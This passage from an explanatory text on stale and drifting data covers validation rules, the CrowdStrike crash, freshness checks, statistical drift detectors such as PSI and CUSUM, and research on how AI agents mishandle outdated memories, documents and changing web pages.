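Industry still widely uses the Google and Amazon tools from 2018 and 2019, along with a similar one, Great Expectations, according to *PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026). Amazon, Google and the data company Databricks also offer such tests as part of their cloud services. The main change is that language models now help write the rules. *A Model-Driven Pipeline for Data Quality Specification and Operationalization* (2026) notes that the suppliers Soda and Great Expectations have added this kind of help, but that people still have to do much of the work of turning a requirement into a working test.

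Chen and colleagues argue that rules inferred from data alone are often too strict or too loose, because they ignore what the data is for. In their invented example, a travel company tests its booking data every night. One batch passes but then crashes a program that sends discount emails, because the program needs an email address for every completed booking and one is missing. The next batch fails the tests because it contains an unfamiliar country code, even though all the company's programs can handle it.

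The PrismaDV system gives a language model the code of each program that will use the data. The model looks for assumptions in the code, such as the need for an email address, and writes a test for each. On 60 tasks using five datasets, PrismaDV scored more than 26 points higher than the alternatives on F1, a measure out of 100 that falls when a method misses problems or raises false alarms.

PrismaDV also discards any rule that the sample data breaks. This removes many faulty rules, but it could remove a good one if the sample contains the error the rule would have caught. For the same reason, any schema inferred from past data will accept a mistake that has always been there. If the import program has always entered 0 when the number of people was unknown, the schema will accept 0 as a valid count.

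*Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) also reports that AI-written tests beat older error detectors on most of the public datasets it used. In *A Multi-Layer Testing Framework for Automated Data Quality Assurance* (2026), additional tests raised the share of planted faults caught from 43.75 to 100 per cent, whether people or a language model wrote them. But the researchers evaluated the tests on the same faults they had used to write them, and left faults involving time for future work.

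Many teams still rely on fixed limits. *From Ad-Hoc Scripts to Orchestrated Pipelines* (2026) describes one such team, whose alarm goes off when the volume of data drops by 90 per cent. The alarm works for total failures but handles weekends, holidays and slow declines poorly, so the team is experimenting with a model that learns the normal pattern. Drift monitoring focuses mainly on slow changes like these declines.

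### The CrowdStrike crash of July 2024

Better rules don't help if the test and the data are based on the same wrong assumption. On 19 July 2024, a data file sent out as an update by the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, even though it had passed an automatic validator. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to an inconsistency about whether a list had 20 or 21 entries.

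CrowdStrike's sensor, a program on each computer, looks for attacks by comparing activity with patterns that the company sends in data files. In February 2024 the company introduced a new type of pattern whose definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed because every pattern in the automated tests and early updates had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value.

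On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a pattern that required a particular value in the 21st field. The validator had approved the pattern because it, like the definition, was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. The sensor supplied only 20, so when it tried to read the 21st, it read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed the computer.

The validator could have applied many more rules from the same definition and still approved the file. The engineers needed a test that didn't depend on the definition, such as loading the file into a real sensor with a specific value in every field. CrowdStrike has since added tests without wildcards for each field and now tests every new set of patterns before release. It also made its tools compare the number of fields with the number of values and stopped the sensor from reading past the end of the list. It adopted staged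 rollout, as Cloudflare did a year later, and gave customers more control over when they receive updates.

### A seven-year-old record that passes every test

The last row of the register table, plot 2207, passes every rule even though it lists a clinic as a warehouse. "Warehouse" is a known category, 0 is an acceptable number of people, and 12 March 2019 is a real date in the past. One extra warehouse also doesn't noticeably change the share of warehouses in the city.

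Schelter and colleagues distinguish two kinds of accuracy that explain this result. A value is *syntactically* accurate if it belongs to the set of allowed values, and *semantically* accurate if it matches the real world. If a red shirt's colour is recorded as "blue", the value is syntactically accurate but semantically inaccurate. "XL" would be syntactically inaccurate because it isn't a colour. Most schema rules test only syntactic accuracy.

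One test in the Amazon system goes a little further. It trains a model to predict one field from the others, and can raise an alarm when the predictions get worse. In an experiment with fashion products, the model predicted a product's brand from its name alone with a score above 97 per cent. A similar test might flag a building labelled "warehouse" with forty people on site. It wouldn't help with the clinic, because the surveyor recorded the whole row in 2019 and its fields are still consistent with one another.

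The system's rules can also fetch data from other sources, such as the billing records that would expose the clinic. When there is no second source, the record's age is the best available warning.

### Observation time and load time

A freshness check can easily measure the wrong age. *Formalizing ETLT and ELTL Design Patterns and Proposing Enhanced Variants* (2025) gives this formula:

Freshness = current time − timestamp of latest batch.

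With the suggested limit of 24 hours, the register always passes the freshness test, because the company copies it every night. Checking the latest survey date in the register instead of the time of the copy wouldn't help, because a surveyor has probably visited some building in the city within the past day. The company has to store a survey date with every record and test each record that a decision depends on.

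Each record therefore needs an *observation time*, when somebody last confirmed the fact, and a *load time*, when the company last copied the record. The nightly copy should change only the load time. Many events can reset a date by accident. If the company moves the register to a new database and keeps only a "last modified" date, every record in the city will look new that night. *Zero-Scan Data Quality* (2026), on monitoring a very large collection of tables, reports that routine sorting and reorganising of stored files registers as a change in the data. A clerk who corrects the spelling of a street can also reset the date.

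A review can also make an old fact look new. Staff reportedly reviewed the Minab school building several times without correcting its label. If the database had counted each review as an observation, the entry would have seemed recent even though nobody had established what the building was. A surveyor who confirms an entry from a desk should leave the observation time unchanged. If the observation time is missing, the company should treat the record as too old and not let an import program fill in today's date, which would make the record look new.

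### Maximum age

If a record has a reliable observation time, the company can set a *maximum age* and refuse to act on anything older without a new check. Under a two-year limit, the clinic's seven-year-old record would fail this test.

*Data Facts* (2026) tested this idea with software agents. Each dataset carried the time of its last update and a maximum age, and the agents rejected data that exceeded it. Wrong decisions caused by stale data fell from 37.6 to 8.8 per cent of 500 requests. In the remaining 44 cases, the data had already changed but was still within its age limit. Results were identical for limits of one, five and ten minutes. A longer limit would normally let more outdated data through, so the test may not resemble real data very closely.

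The agents rejected 312 of the 500 requests. The paper reports no false alarms, but it counts every rejection of data over the limit as correct, whether or not the data had changed. If the agents without the check faced the same requests, they made 188 wrong decisions, and the check prevented 144 of them. More than half of the rejected requests would then have led to a right decision without the check.

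A land register would produce far more unnecessary rejections. If 2 per cent of records become false each year, as assumed earlier, about 99 in every 100 are still correct after six months. The company must send someone to check all 100 to find the false one. If it can't afford those visits, its managers will probably start to waive the limit, as the commanders did with the alerts before the Minab strike.

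### Heartbeats

A feed that reports only changes may send nothing because nothing has changed or because the link is dead. A substation that sends a reading only when its load changes can show that its link still works by also sending a *heartbeat*, a short signal sent at regular intervals even when there is nothing new to report. With a heartbeat every ten seconds and an alarm after three missed signals, the control room learns of a dead link in about half a minute.

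But the heartbeat proves only that the equipment sending it is working. If the load sensor freezes while the radio beside it keeps transmitting, the control room will receive a normal heartbeat and a false reading. The heartbeat is more useful if it includes the time of the sensor's latest measurement, though a broken sensor can keep taking new measurements that are all wrong. A heartbeat from the land register's computer is even weaker evidence that the data is current, since the computer can run for years without a surveyor visiting the harbour.

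A feed can also deliver bad data on time. *Zero-Scan Data Quality* describes an incident in which an old program began writing invalid data to an important table. It marked every record as inactive and dropped about 3 per cent of the rows, which affected 17 other applications and reports to customers. The company's review noted that nobody had set up freshness alerts, and the paper argues that monitoring when data arrived would have revealed the problem within minutes. That may be right if the program wrote at an unusual time, but the table would have passed a test that checked only for old data, because the bad records were new. A simple schema rule on the share of inactive records would have stopped them.

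## Drift monitoring and how long it takes to notice

*Drift* is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in how that data relates to the right answer. Drift monitoring compares recent data with older data and raises an alarm if the two differ too much, whereas schema rules compare data with fixed limits.

Suppose developers turn old warehouses into flats, and surveyors record the changes. The electricity company's register now lists fewer warehouses, so the model's inputs have changed, but the model may still score every building correctly. Suppose instead that many warehouses start storing refrigerated medicine. The register stays the same, but a power cut at a warehouse now does more damage than it did in the model's training data. Let X be the inputs and Y the right answer. The flats change P(X), the mix of inputs, while the refrigerated medicine changes P(Y|X), the probability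 of each answer given the inputs.

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring methods, notes that a change in inputs may be harmless, while a change in P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome given the inputs, usually makes predictions worse and is hard to detect. A program can measure inputs as soon as they arrive, but it needs the actual outcomes to measure P(Y|X). Without them, a monitor can detect only a change in the inputs, according to research cited in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026).

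Stale records are hard to detect by monitoring a model's inputs. Entries in the land register stay the same while the buildings change, so the word "warehouse" predicts the damage from a power cut less accurately over time. P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome given the inputs, therefore changes without any visible change in the inputs.

### The population stability index

The *population stability index* (PSI), widely used in credit scoring, measures how far the mix of inputs has moved. An engineer sorts the data into bins, such as types of building or ranges of income. If e is the share of older records in a bin and a is the share of recent ones, then

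PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e),

where Σ means adding up the results for all the bins. Suppose that last year's disconnection lists were half warehouses and half shops, and this month's are 60 per cent warehouses and 40 per cent shops. The index is

(0.6 − 0.5) ln(0.6/0.5) + (0.4 − 0.5) ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.018 + 0.022 = 0.04.

Each term is positive whenever its bin's share has changed, so a rise in one bin can't cancel a fall in another. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the usual interpretation: a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. By that standard, a move from 50/50 to 60/40 is not a substantial change. The split would have to reach about 66/34 for a small change and 74/26 for a substantial one.

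These limits don't account for the amount of data. The index is 0.04 for both six warehouses in a list of ten and 6,000 in a list of 10,000, although the first could easily be chance and the second could not. The index also becomes infinite if a category appears in one dataset but not the other.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured how often such limits cause false alarms. The experiment simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 fields and drew every day's batch from the same data, so there was no real drift. With an alarm limit of 0.2, the PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days when batches contained 50 records, on 29 days with 100 records, and on an average of 1.6 days with 200. Chance explains much of this, because with ten bins and n records, random variation alone produces an average PSI of about 9/n, which is 0.18 for 50 records and 0.045 for 200.

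Two other detectors in the experiment gave false alarms on fewer than one day in 30, on average. One of them, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and caught the biggest planted shift on up to 90 per cent of days. The other caught almost nothing, so a low false-alarm rate is poor evidence that a detector works. Singh concludes that stricter limits reduce false alarms but miss more shifts. That trade-off is real, but the study's detailed results list the same false-alarm counts with and without the stricter limits.

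Large samples cause a different problem, because a test can detect differences too small to matter. *Label-Free Detection* cites a study of deployed supply-chain models where every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found a highly significant change, but none mattered in practice.

### CUSUM and the cost of fewer false alarms

The PSI needs a full batch of data, while a *sequential* detector updates its result after every reading and can raise an alarm as soon as there is enough evidence. The best-known example is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which E. S. Page introduced in 1954.

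Suppose a reading normally averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the company wants to know if the average rises to 0.5. CUSUM gives each reading x a score, the logarithm of how many times more likely x is after the rise than before it. If the readings follow a bell curve, the score is 0.5x − 0.125. CUSUM adds up the scores, resets the sum to zero whenever it would go negative, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a chosen threshold.

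| Reading | Score | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.025 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| −0.3 | −0.275 | 0.150 |
| 1.5 | 0.625 | 0.775 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 1.100 |

Before the rise, the average score is −0.125, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. Afterwards, the average is +0.125, so the sum climbs. In an example from *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), the data changed at the 200th observation, and CUSUM with a threshold of 10 raised the alarm at the 212th.

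A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays the real one. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) states the classical result. If a detector averages γ readings between false alarms, and each reading after the change supplies D units of evidence on average, then even the best detector has a delay of roughly

ln(γ) / D

readings. CUSUM approaches this limit as false alarms become very rare. For a shift in the average of a bell curve, D is half the square of the shift in standard deviations, or 0.125 here. With one false alarm per 10,000 readings, the delay is 9.2/0.125, or about 74 readings. With one per million, it is about 110. (The formula is a little pessimistic at these settings. A standard correction for bell-curve data takes about 25 readings off both figures.)

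Making false alarms a hundred times rarer adds only 37 readings to the detection delay. Small shifts take far longer to detect, because the delay is inversely proportional to the square of the shift's size. At one false alarm per 10,000 readings, a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation would take about 1,840 readings to detect.

A detector's test schedule can also delay detection. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) examines ADWIN, a popular detector that runs its test only at fixed intervals. With a test every 32 observations, ADWIN took about 23 observations on average to detect a large shift, including roughly 15 spent waiting for the next test.

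### Fast decisions and slow outcomes

A detector that counts readings speeds up with the system it monitors. In the earlier example, the slow company makes 10 decisions a day and the fast one makes 1,000. If every decision supplies one reading, the slow company needs more than a week to collect 74 readings, and the fast company needs less than two hours. At the same setting, the fast company gets a false alarm every 10 days and the slow one every 1,000 days. The fast company can match the slow one by allowing only one false alarm per million readings, and it will still detect the shift in under three hours.

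Monitoring the input data can't show whether the decisions were right. Suppose the share of wrong decisions doubles from 2 to 4 per cent, and the company learns the outcome of each decision after 30 days. Each outcome provides only about 0.008 nats of evidence of the change, so a CUSUM test set to allow one false alarm per 10,000 outcomes needs about 1,160 outcomes to detect it.

| | Slow company | Fast company |
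|---|---|---|
| Decisions a day | 10 | 1,000 |
| Time to make 1,160 decisions | 116 days | 1.2 days |
| Wait for their outcomes | 30 days | 30 days |
| Extra wrong decisions before the alarm | 29 | about 620 |

If outcomes arrived immediately, both companies would make about 23 extra wrong decisions before the alarm. The 30-day wait for outcomes adds 6 for the slow company and 600 for the fast one. Checking decisions by hand also takes time, since an engineer who telephones 50 randomly chosen buildings a day needs about 23 days to collect 1,160 answers, however fast the company makes decisions.

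Many organisations wait longer than 30 days to learn outcomes. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives the examples of a bank that confirms a fraud only after a dispute, or learns of a loan default months after approving the loan. Some outcomes are never known, such as whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A drift detector that relies on errors therefore covers only the cases with known outcomes, which may differ from the rest.

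In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay tested how much such delays matter. They built a simulation from a mental health survey of technology workers and trained a model to predict who had sought treatment. They then gradually weakened the link between seeking treatment and reporting whether a condition interfered with work, while leaving the inputs unchanged. The share of the model's positive predictions that were right fell from 78 per cent to below 70.

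None of the three input monitors gave a reliable alarm. One raised sporadic alerts, but they were unrelated to the size of the change. A detector that compared predictions with outcomes caught the change if the outcomes arrived soon enough. At 300 people a day, it first raised an alarm after about 10 days with immediate outcomes and about 17 days with a one-week delay. With a delay of a month or a year, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended, after roughly five weeks. The researchers had designed the change to be invisible in the inputs, so the experiment confirms that input monitors can miss such changes, but it can't show how often they occur in practice.

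After an alarm, somebody still has to find the cause and stop the process, which took Cloudflare's engineers nearly three hours.

### How detectors performed in tests

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared methods for detecting changes in images. They took two standard collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs, and altered some of the images by adding noise, rotating them or removing examples of one category. The most successful method compared the outputs of an image classifier on the old and new images. It detected this share of the changes:

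| Share of images altered | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

When only a tenth of the images were altered, tests on even 10,000 images missed a third of the changes. The averages include some very faint alterations, which are hard to detect at any sample size. The methods also detected harmless changes, such as a difference between the official training and test sets of handwritten digits. This difference arose partly because people drew the sixes slightly differently, and it didn't noticeably affect the classifier.

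Real hospital data gave similar results. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used a model for detecting 14 conditions and 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020. When COVID-19 arrived, the mix of patients and the patterns in their lungs changed in ways obvious to radiologists, but the model's overall accuracy stayed about the same. A monitor that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the change, though with a delay.

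A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would have missed the change the pandemic caused in its data. That may be acceptable if the model still works, but an average over 14 conditions can hide a decline in one of them. The study also took its "right answers" from a program that read radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect such programs too.

How quickly the monitor detected a change again depended on sample size. When the researchers artificially raised the proportion of male patients, 500 images were never enough to detect the change. With 4,000 images, the monitor detected an increase of 40 per cent. A large hospital may take days to collect 4,000 X-rays, and a small one may take months. The monitor's sensitivity also varied by age group. It detected a 5 per cent increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but an increase in those over 65 had to reach 30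 per cent before the monitor detected it.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, simulated the use of a model that predicts deaths in hospital, using records from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They found no shift when they treated the pandemic as one long period, but they found one in April 2020, during the first wave, when they used a moving 14-day window. The choice of window can therefore determine whether a monitor detects a shift.

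The monitor also detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. After those changes, the model became noticeably worse at ranking the risks of patients with respiratory disease. But when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of a heart test, the monitor detected no change. That could mean either that the switch didn't harm the model or that the monitor missed a change in what a data field meant.

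An alarm also doesn't show whether a change affects diagnoses. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) applied 30 changes, such as blur and lower contrast, to chest X-rays and ran them through two public models. A monitor of the models' internal representation of the images raised an alarm in 97 per cent of cases, and a monitor of their outputs in 52 per cent. In six further tests, the researchers altered the internal representation without changing any output, so no diagnosis could have changed. The first monitor raised an alarm in all six tests, and the output monitor raised none.

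Watching outputs therefore avoids some pointless alarms. A change in outputs doesn't prove harm either, since it can happen when patients really are sicker. The signal that best predicted a loss of accuracy also varied with how the researchers measured accuracy. Both models had performed below the study's own standard before the changes, so the results concern what monitors measure, not whether the models are safe to use.

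Several recent methods are designed to detect only harmful changes. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a monitor that provably flags changes that worsen the model's performance, but only under certain assumptions about the change and the correct answers. *WATCH* (2025) presents a method that adapts to mild changes in inputs and is designed to identify whether a harmful change comes from unfamiliar inputs or from a new relation between inputs and answers.

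Engineers rarely know in advance what kind of change to look for, especially in text. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that revises its guess about what has changed as data arrives. Before each observation, it bets imaginary money on that guess, for example that medical notes have become longer. If nothing has changed, the bets don't make money on average. If the winnings grow large enough, the monitor raises an alarm.

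In tests on three real datasets, including one from an AI "scribe" that a clinic used to draft medical notes, the adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed-target monitors with the same false alarm rate. As few as 30 examples of normal data were enough to keep false alarms under control in practice, which would help a clinic that has just installed a system.

### Frozen feeds and single records

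If a feed freezes, its data stops changing, so a detector that looks for change finds none. For example, if a program copies yesterday's data into today's batch, every a equals its e and the PSI is exactly zero, the best possible score.

Peysakhovich and Sieradzki (2026), in *How to spot outliers*, tested ways of detecting data errors in risk calculations from the bank UBS, covering 183 credit-derivative trades over 129 trading days. They planted eight kinds of error, including values that stayed frozen for three days. All six statistical detectors missed every frozen value. A simple rule that flagged any value unchanged since the previous day caught them all, with no false alarms. A combination of the methods found 58 per cent of slow drift in the easiest dataset and none in the most volatile one.

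A statistical detector could measure how much a value usually moves and treat too little movement as suspicious, so the study's conclusion that no purely statistical method can find frozen values goes too far. The six detectors it tested looked for values that were unusually large, small or isolated.

The simple rule worked because the bank's figures normally change every day. It would be useless for a land register, where almost every entry stays the same from day to day. Water meters fall in between. *The Tethys Dataset* (2026), which describes seven years of hourly readings, notes that a stalled meter and an empty building produce identical numbers. To tell them apart, an engineer needs other evidence, such as a heartbeat signal from the meter or a visit to the building.

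A single stale record is even harder to find this way. If the register lists 100,000 buildings and a tenth of them are warehouses, correcting the clinic's entry would change the share of warehouses by one thousandth of a percentage point and produce a PSI of about one billionth. PSI usually has to reach 0.1 to count as even a small change. Rabanser and colleagues state that their methods compare whole collections of data and can't show whether any one example is abnormal.

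Stale records don't necessarily become easier to detect as they accumulate. At the rate of change assumed earlier, about 13,000 of the 100,000 entries would be wrong after seven years without a survey. The PSI would still be zero, because nobody had changed an entry. Checking a random sample of buildings in person would reveal the problem.

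## What AI agents do with out-of-date memories, documents and tool results

In March 2026 Amazon reported that an AI tool had given one of its engineers inaccurate advice that it had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer followed the advice, which contributed to an outage on Amazon's shopping website or app. The company called this a user error and blamed its own systems for letting the error spread further than it should have. Amazon didn't say what the advice was or how old the wiki page was.

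Amazon gave this account to dispute press coverage. The Financial Times report *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* had quoted a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to the note, junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon replied that only one of the outages involved an AI tool, that none involved AI-written code, and that it had introduced no new approval rule. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that the Financial Times saw a later version of the note without the reference to generative AI, and that CNBC reported a senior vice-president's plan to introduce "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

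The two sides may partly be counting different things, because Amazon's reply covers outages within a single week and the briefing note covers several months. They don't disagree about the wiki. An engineer who opens a wiki page can usually see when it was last edited and may notice that it mentions a retired server, but advice from an AI tool can leave out both clues.

Agents can pick up outdated facts from their memory of earlier conversations, notes and documents that others wrote, and pages or records they read while working. Researchers have tested all three, mostly in 2026.

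### Memories that a later remark makes false

Suppose someone tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day. Months later they mention breaking a leg playing basketball, then ask for a commuting plan. They never said they had stopped cycling, but a good assistant shouldn't suggest a bicycle.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a benchmark of 400 such scenarios. In each one, a later remark makes an earlier one false without openly contradicting it. In some, both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle sets up the utilities for a new flat in Portland. Others require a further inference, like the one from the broken leg to the commute. Language models wrote the conversations, and human experts reviewed and edited them. The researchers placed the two remarks within up to 150,000 tokens (word fragments) of mostly unrelated conversation.

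Each scenario was tested with three kinds of question. A direct question asks whether the old fact still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work. A question with a false assumption takes the old fact for granted, such as a request for a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day. An ordinary request, such as one for this week's commuting plan, mentions neither remark. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over both kinds of scenario.

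| Model | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.0% | 1.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.8% | 0.5% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.8% | 0.8% | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
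| MiniMax-M2.5 | 8.0% | 3.3% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.3% | 0% | 1.5% | 2.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro could usually work out that a fact was outdated when asked directly, but it usually went along with requests that took the same fact for granted. Users who have forgotten to mention a change will tend to make such requests.

Chao and colleagues also tested five programs that store and search an assistant's memories, all running on GPT-4o mini. The best, LightMem, scored 17.8 per cent overall, and the other four did worse than GPT-4o mini on its own. LightMem retrieved the later remark for 67.8 per cent of the ordinary requests, but still gave a wrong answer in 78.6 per cent of those cases. For questions with a false assumption, it failed 99 per cent of the time even when it had retrieved the later remark.

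Part of the problem arose when LightMem stored the new remark. In 60.5 per cent of cases, it retrieved the old memory at that point and could have corrected it. But it classified only 3.3 per cent of those old memories as needing an update, so the rest remained alongside the new versions.

The researchers built a prototype, CUPMem, that makes this decision explicitly. It looks for older memories that new information might affect and marks each as still valid, outdated, replaced or uncertain. With GPT-4o mini, CUPMem scored 68 per cent overall, ahead of every other system tested. Most of its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro came from questions with a false assumption, where CUPMem scored 76.5 per cent. On ordinary requests it scored 37.5 per cent, below Gemini's 63 per cent, so marking a memory as outdated didn't ensure that the model planned around the change.

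The scores measure performance on deliberately hard cases, not how often an assistant's memories are wrong. Some of the expected inferences are also debatable. In one example, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion, driven indoors by dry heat, in a boot. The benchmark treats the Portland address as outdated, but the user might be on holiday. It would be safer for an assistant to ask where the user lives than to change the address silently.

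### Notes and documents that contain the old fact

Search programs often give a model the old and new versions of a fact together. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested how much harm the old version does. They gave two models numbered statements and told them that a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one. An early statement might say that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one might say that Thomas Kyd did.

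Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B both answered all 74 questions correctly when given the newest fact and three unrelated ones for each question. When the researchers replaced one unrelated fact with the outdated version, accuracy fell to 44.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8 per cent for Qwen3-14B. All 50 errors repeated the outdated fact.

Qwen2.5 was less accurate when given more text. It answered 45 of 100 questions correctly when a search returned about four statements per question, but 32 when it had about 34 statements, even though these always included the newest version.

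These are small models, and their training supported the old answer because Beaumarchais really did write the play. Training covers much less about a company's internal servers, so a model might be more likely to use a correction to a wiki page about them. The experiment can't distinguish the effect of a statement being old from the effect of it being familiar.

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested agents on tasks that required them to act, in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. For example, a user might agree a refund, change the amount in a later session, and then ask the agent to pay it. The agent succeeded only if it used the latest amount. The success rates below are for GPT-4.1 mini on tasks with a changed fact, and each range covers the three kinds of work.

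| What the agent kept from earlier sessions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full transcripts in order | 95–100% |
| A list of facts, overwritten when one changed | 75–100% |
| A summary, rewritten after each session | 70–100% |
| The list of facts plus a search of old sessions | 50–80% |
| A search of old sessions alone | 35–70% |

Adding a search to the list of facts made it perform worse, because the search returned old values that the list had overwritten. When the researchers also planted outdated records at a rate of 30 per cent, the combination's success rate on customer-support tasks fell by a further 25 percentage points.

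With search alone, the agent could see the correct value in 55 of the hardest tasks but failed to use it in 25 of them (45 per cent). This figure is an upper limit, because the program that compared the agent's actions with the expected value sometimes missed a correct value written in a different format. A person checked 100 of the program's results and disagreed with seven, all for this reason.

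Agents with full transcripts did far better in Mishra and Mishra's tasks than the models in *STALE* did, although those models also had both the earlier and later remarks in their input. Users in Mishra and Mishra's tasks revised the fact outright, whereas users in *STALE* never mentioned that the old fact had changed. *STALE*'s long histories may also have made its task harder, since Mishra and Mishra's covered only a few sessions. The comparison suggests that current models handle an announced change much better than one they have to infer. The clinic's move into the warehouse was neither announced nor mentioned in any record that the disconnection program could read, so an agent would have had nothing to infer it from.

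An agent may also have to decide which of its notes to check. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six one-line memories from earlier work, each with a link to its source record. One was a warning against repeating a targeted discount because an earlier one had driven customers away. That warning had been withdrawn in a newer record. Before responding to a competitor's price cut, the agent could check the source records for only two of the six memories.

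The main experiment tested six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They looked up the warning in 20 per cent of trials, compared with the third expected from picking two memories at random. When the researcher replaced the warning with a neutral remark, the agents looked up the same memory in 67 per cent of trials. The firm warning seems to have made further checking look unnecessary.

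When the warning was out of date, the agents followed it in 116 of 150 decisions (77 per cent), mostly because they had not chosen to look up the newer record. All 32 agents that did look it up acted on it. When the researcher used one of each agent's two look-ups to show it the newer record, 145 of 150 acted on it.

In a later experiment, agents with two look-ups chose the warning's record 17 per cent of the time, and agents with four chose it 88.7 per cent of the time. An organisation that halves the number of look-ups to save time could therefore lose much more than half of their benefit. Telling agents with two look-ups to prefer memories that state a limit on a possible action removed most of the errors, but showing the date of the latest source record beside each memory made little difference.

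The invented company missed a useful discount because its agent followed an outdated warning. An outdated permission, like the entry that put the clinic on the disconnection list, could do more harm. In earlier work, Nakayashiki found that agents mostly check memories that support their plan, so they might catch outdated permissions more often than outdated warnings. The experiment used two invented business scenarios, so it can't show how often real agents inherit outdated warnings.

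### Pages that change while the model is reasoning

Even information an agent has just read can be out of date by the time the agent acts. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The agent reads a price of $500 and spends ten seconds working out its next step. Meanwhile the price rises to $700, but the "buy" button stays in the same place, and the agent clicks it.

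Computer scientists call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. The delayed program in the AWS outage had the same fault. Agents are especially prone to it because a language model takes several seconds to choose an action, and the page can change in that time. A person watching the screen would probably notice the new price, but many agents see only a snapshot taken before they began to reason.

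The risk depends on how fast the facts change. If a price changes every ten minutes on average, the formula for old records gives a 1.7 per cent chance (1 − e^(−1/60)) that it will change during ten seconds of reasoning. If the agent reads the price at the start of a task and buys five minutes later, the chance that the price has changed is 39 per cent. Working twice as fast would cut that chance to 22 per cent, so speed reduces this kind of error.

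Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 tasks from an existing test set covering banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. They labelled the tasks by hand and found 56 in which a later step relied on something read in an earlier step staying the same. For example, an agent may read a calendar, find a free hour and then book it. The 56 are tasks where a change could cause an error, whether or not one occurred.

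The researchers ran the tasks with GPT-4o and measured an average of 1.7 seconds between linked steps in the Slack tasks. They also report that 12 per cent of completed runs contained the weakness, or 8 per cent with their defences in place. That seems inconsistent with 56 tasks out of 66. The 12 per cent may include only the runs their automatic detector flagged, and the detector found just 14 per cent of the vulnerable plans the agent produced. If so, the true share was much higher.

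In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether changes to a web page mislead agents. They ran ten open-source web-browsing agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. Each constructed page changed on a schedule after it first loaded.

| What changed | Examples | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A pop-up covered a link, or a late advertisement moved an item | 7 of 10 |
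| Content | A price, bid or stock level changed | 10 of 10 |
| Validity | A login code or puzzle expired | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that coped with layout changes found the button in the page's code. The other seven clicked a position on the screen, so if an advertisement had moved there, they clicked that instead. Finding the right button didn't help when the price beside it had changed.

Each step of reasoning typically took 5 to 15 seconds. Instructing the agent to be careful about page updates didn't reduce the failures, since it still had only the old snapshot to reason from. A guard that rechecked the page just before each action prevented them. The researchers timed the changes on their constructed pages to fall within the delay, so the results show how agents respond to a change, but not how often changes happen. The real websites changed on their own, but there were only five.

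### Why models miss an outdated fact

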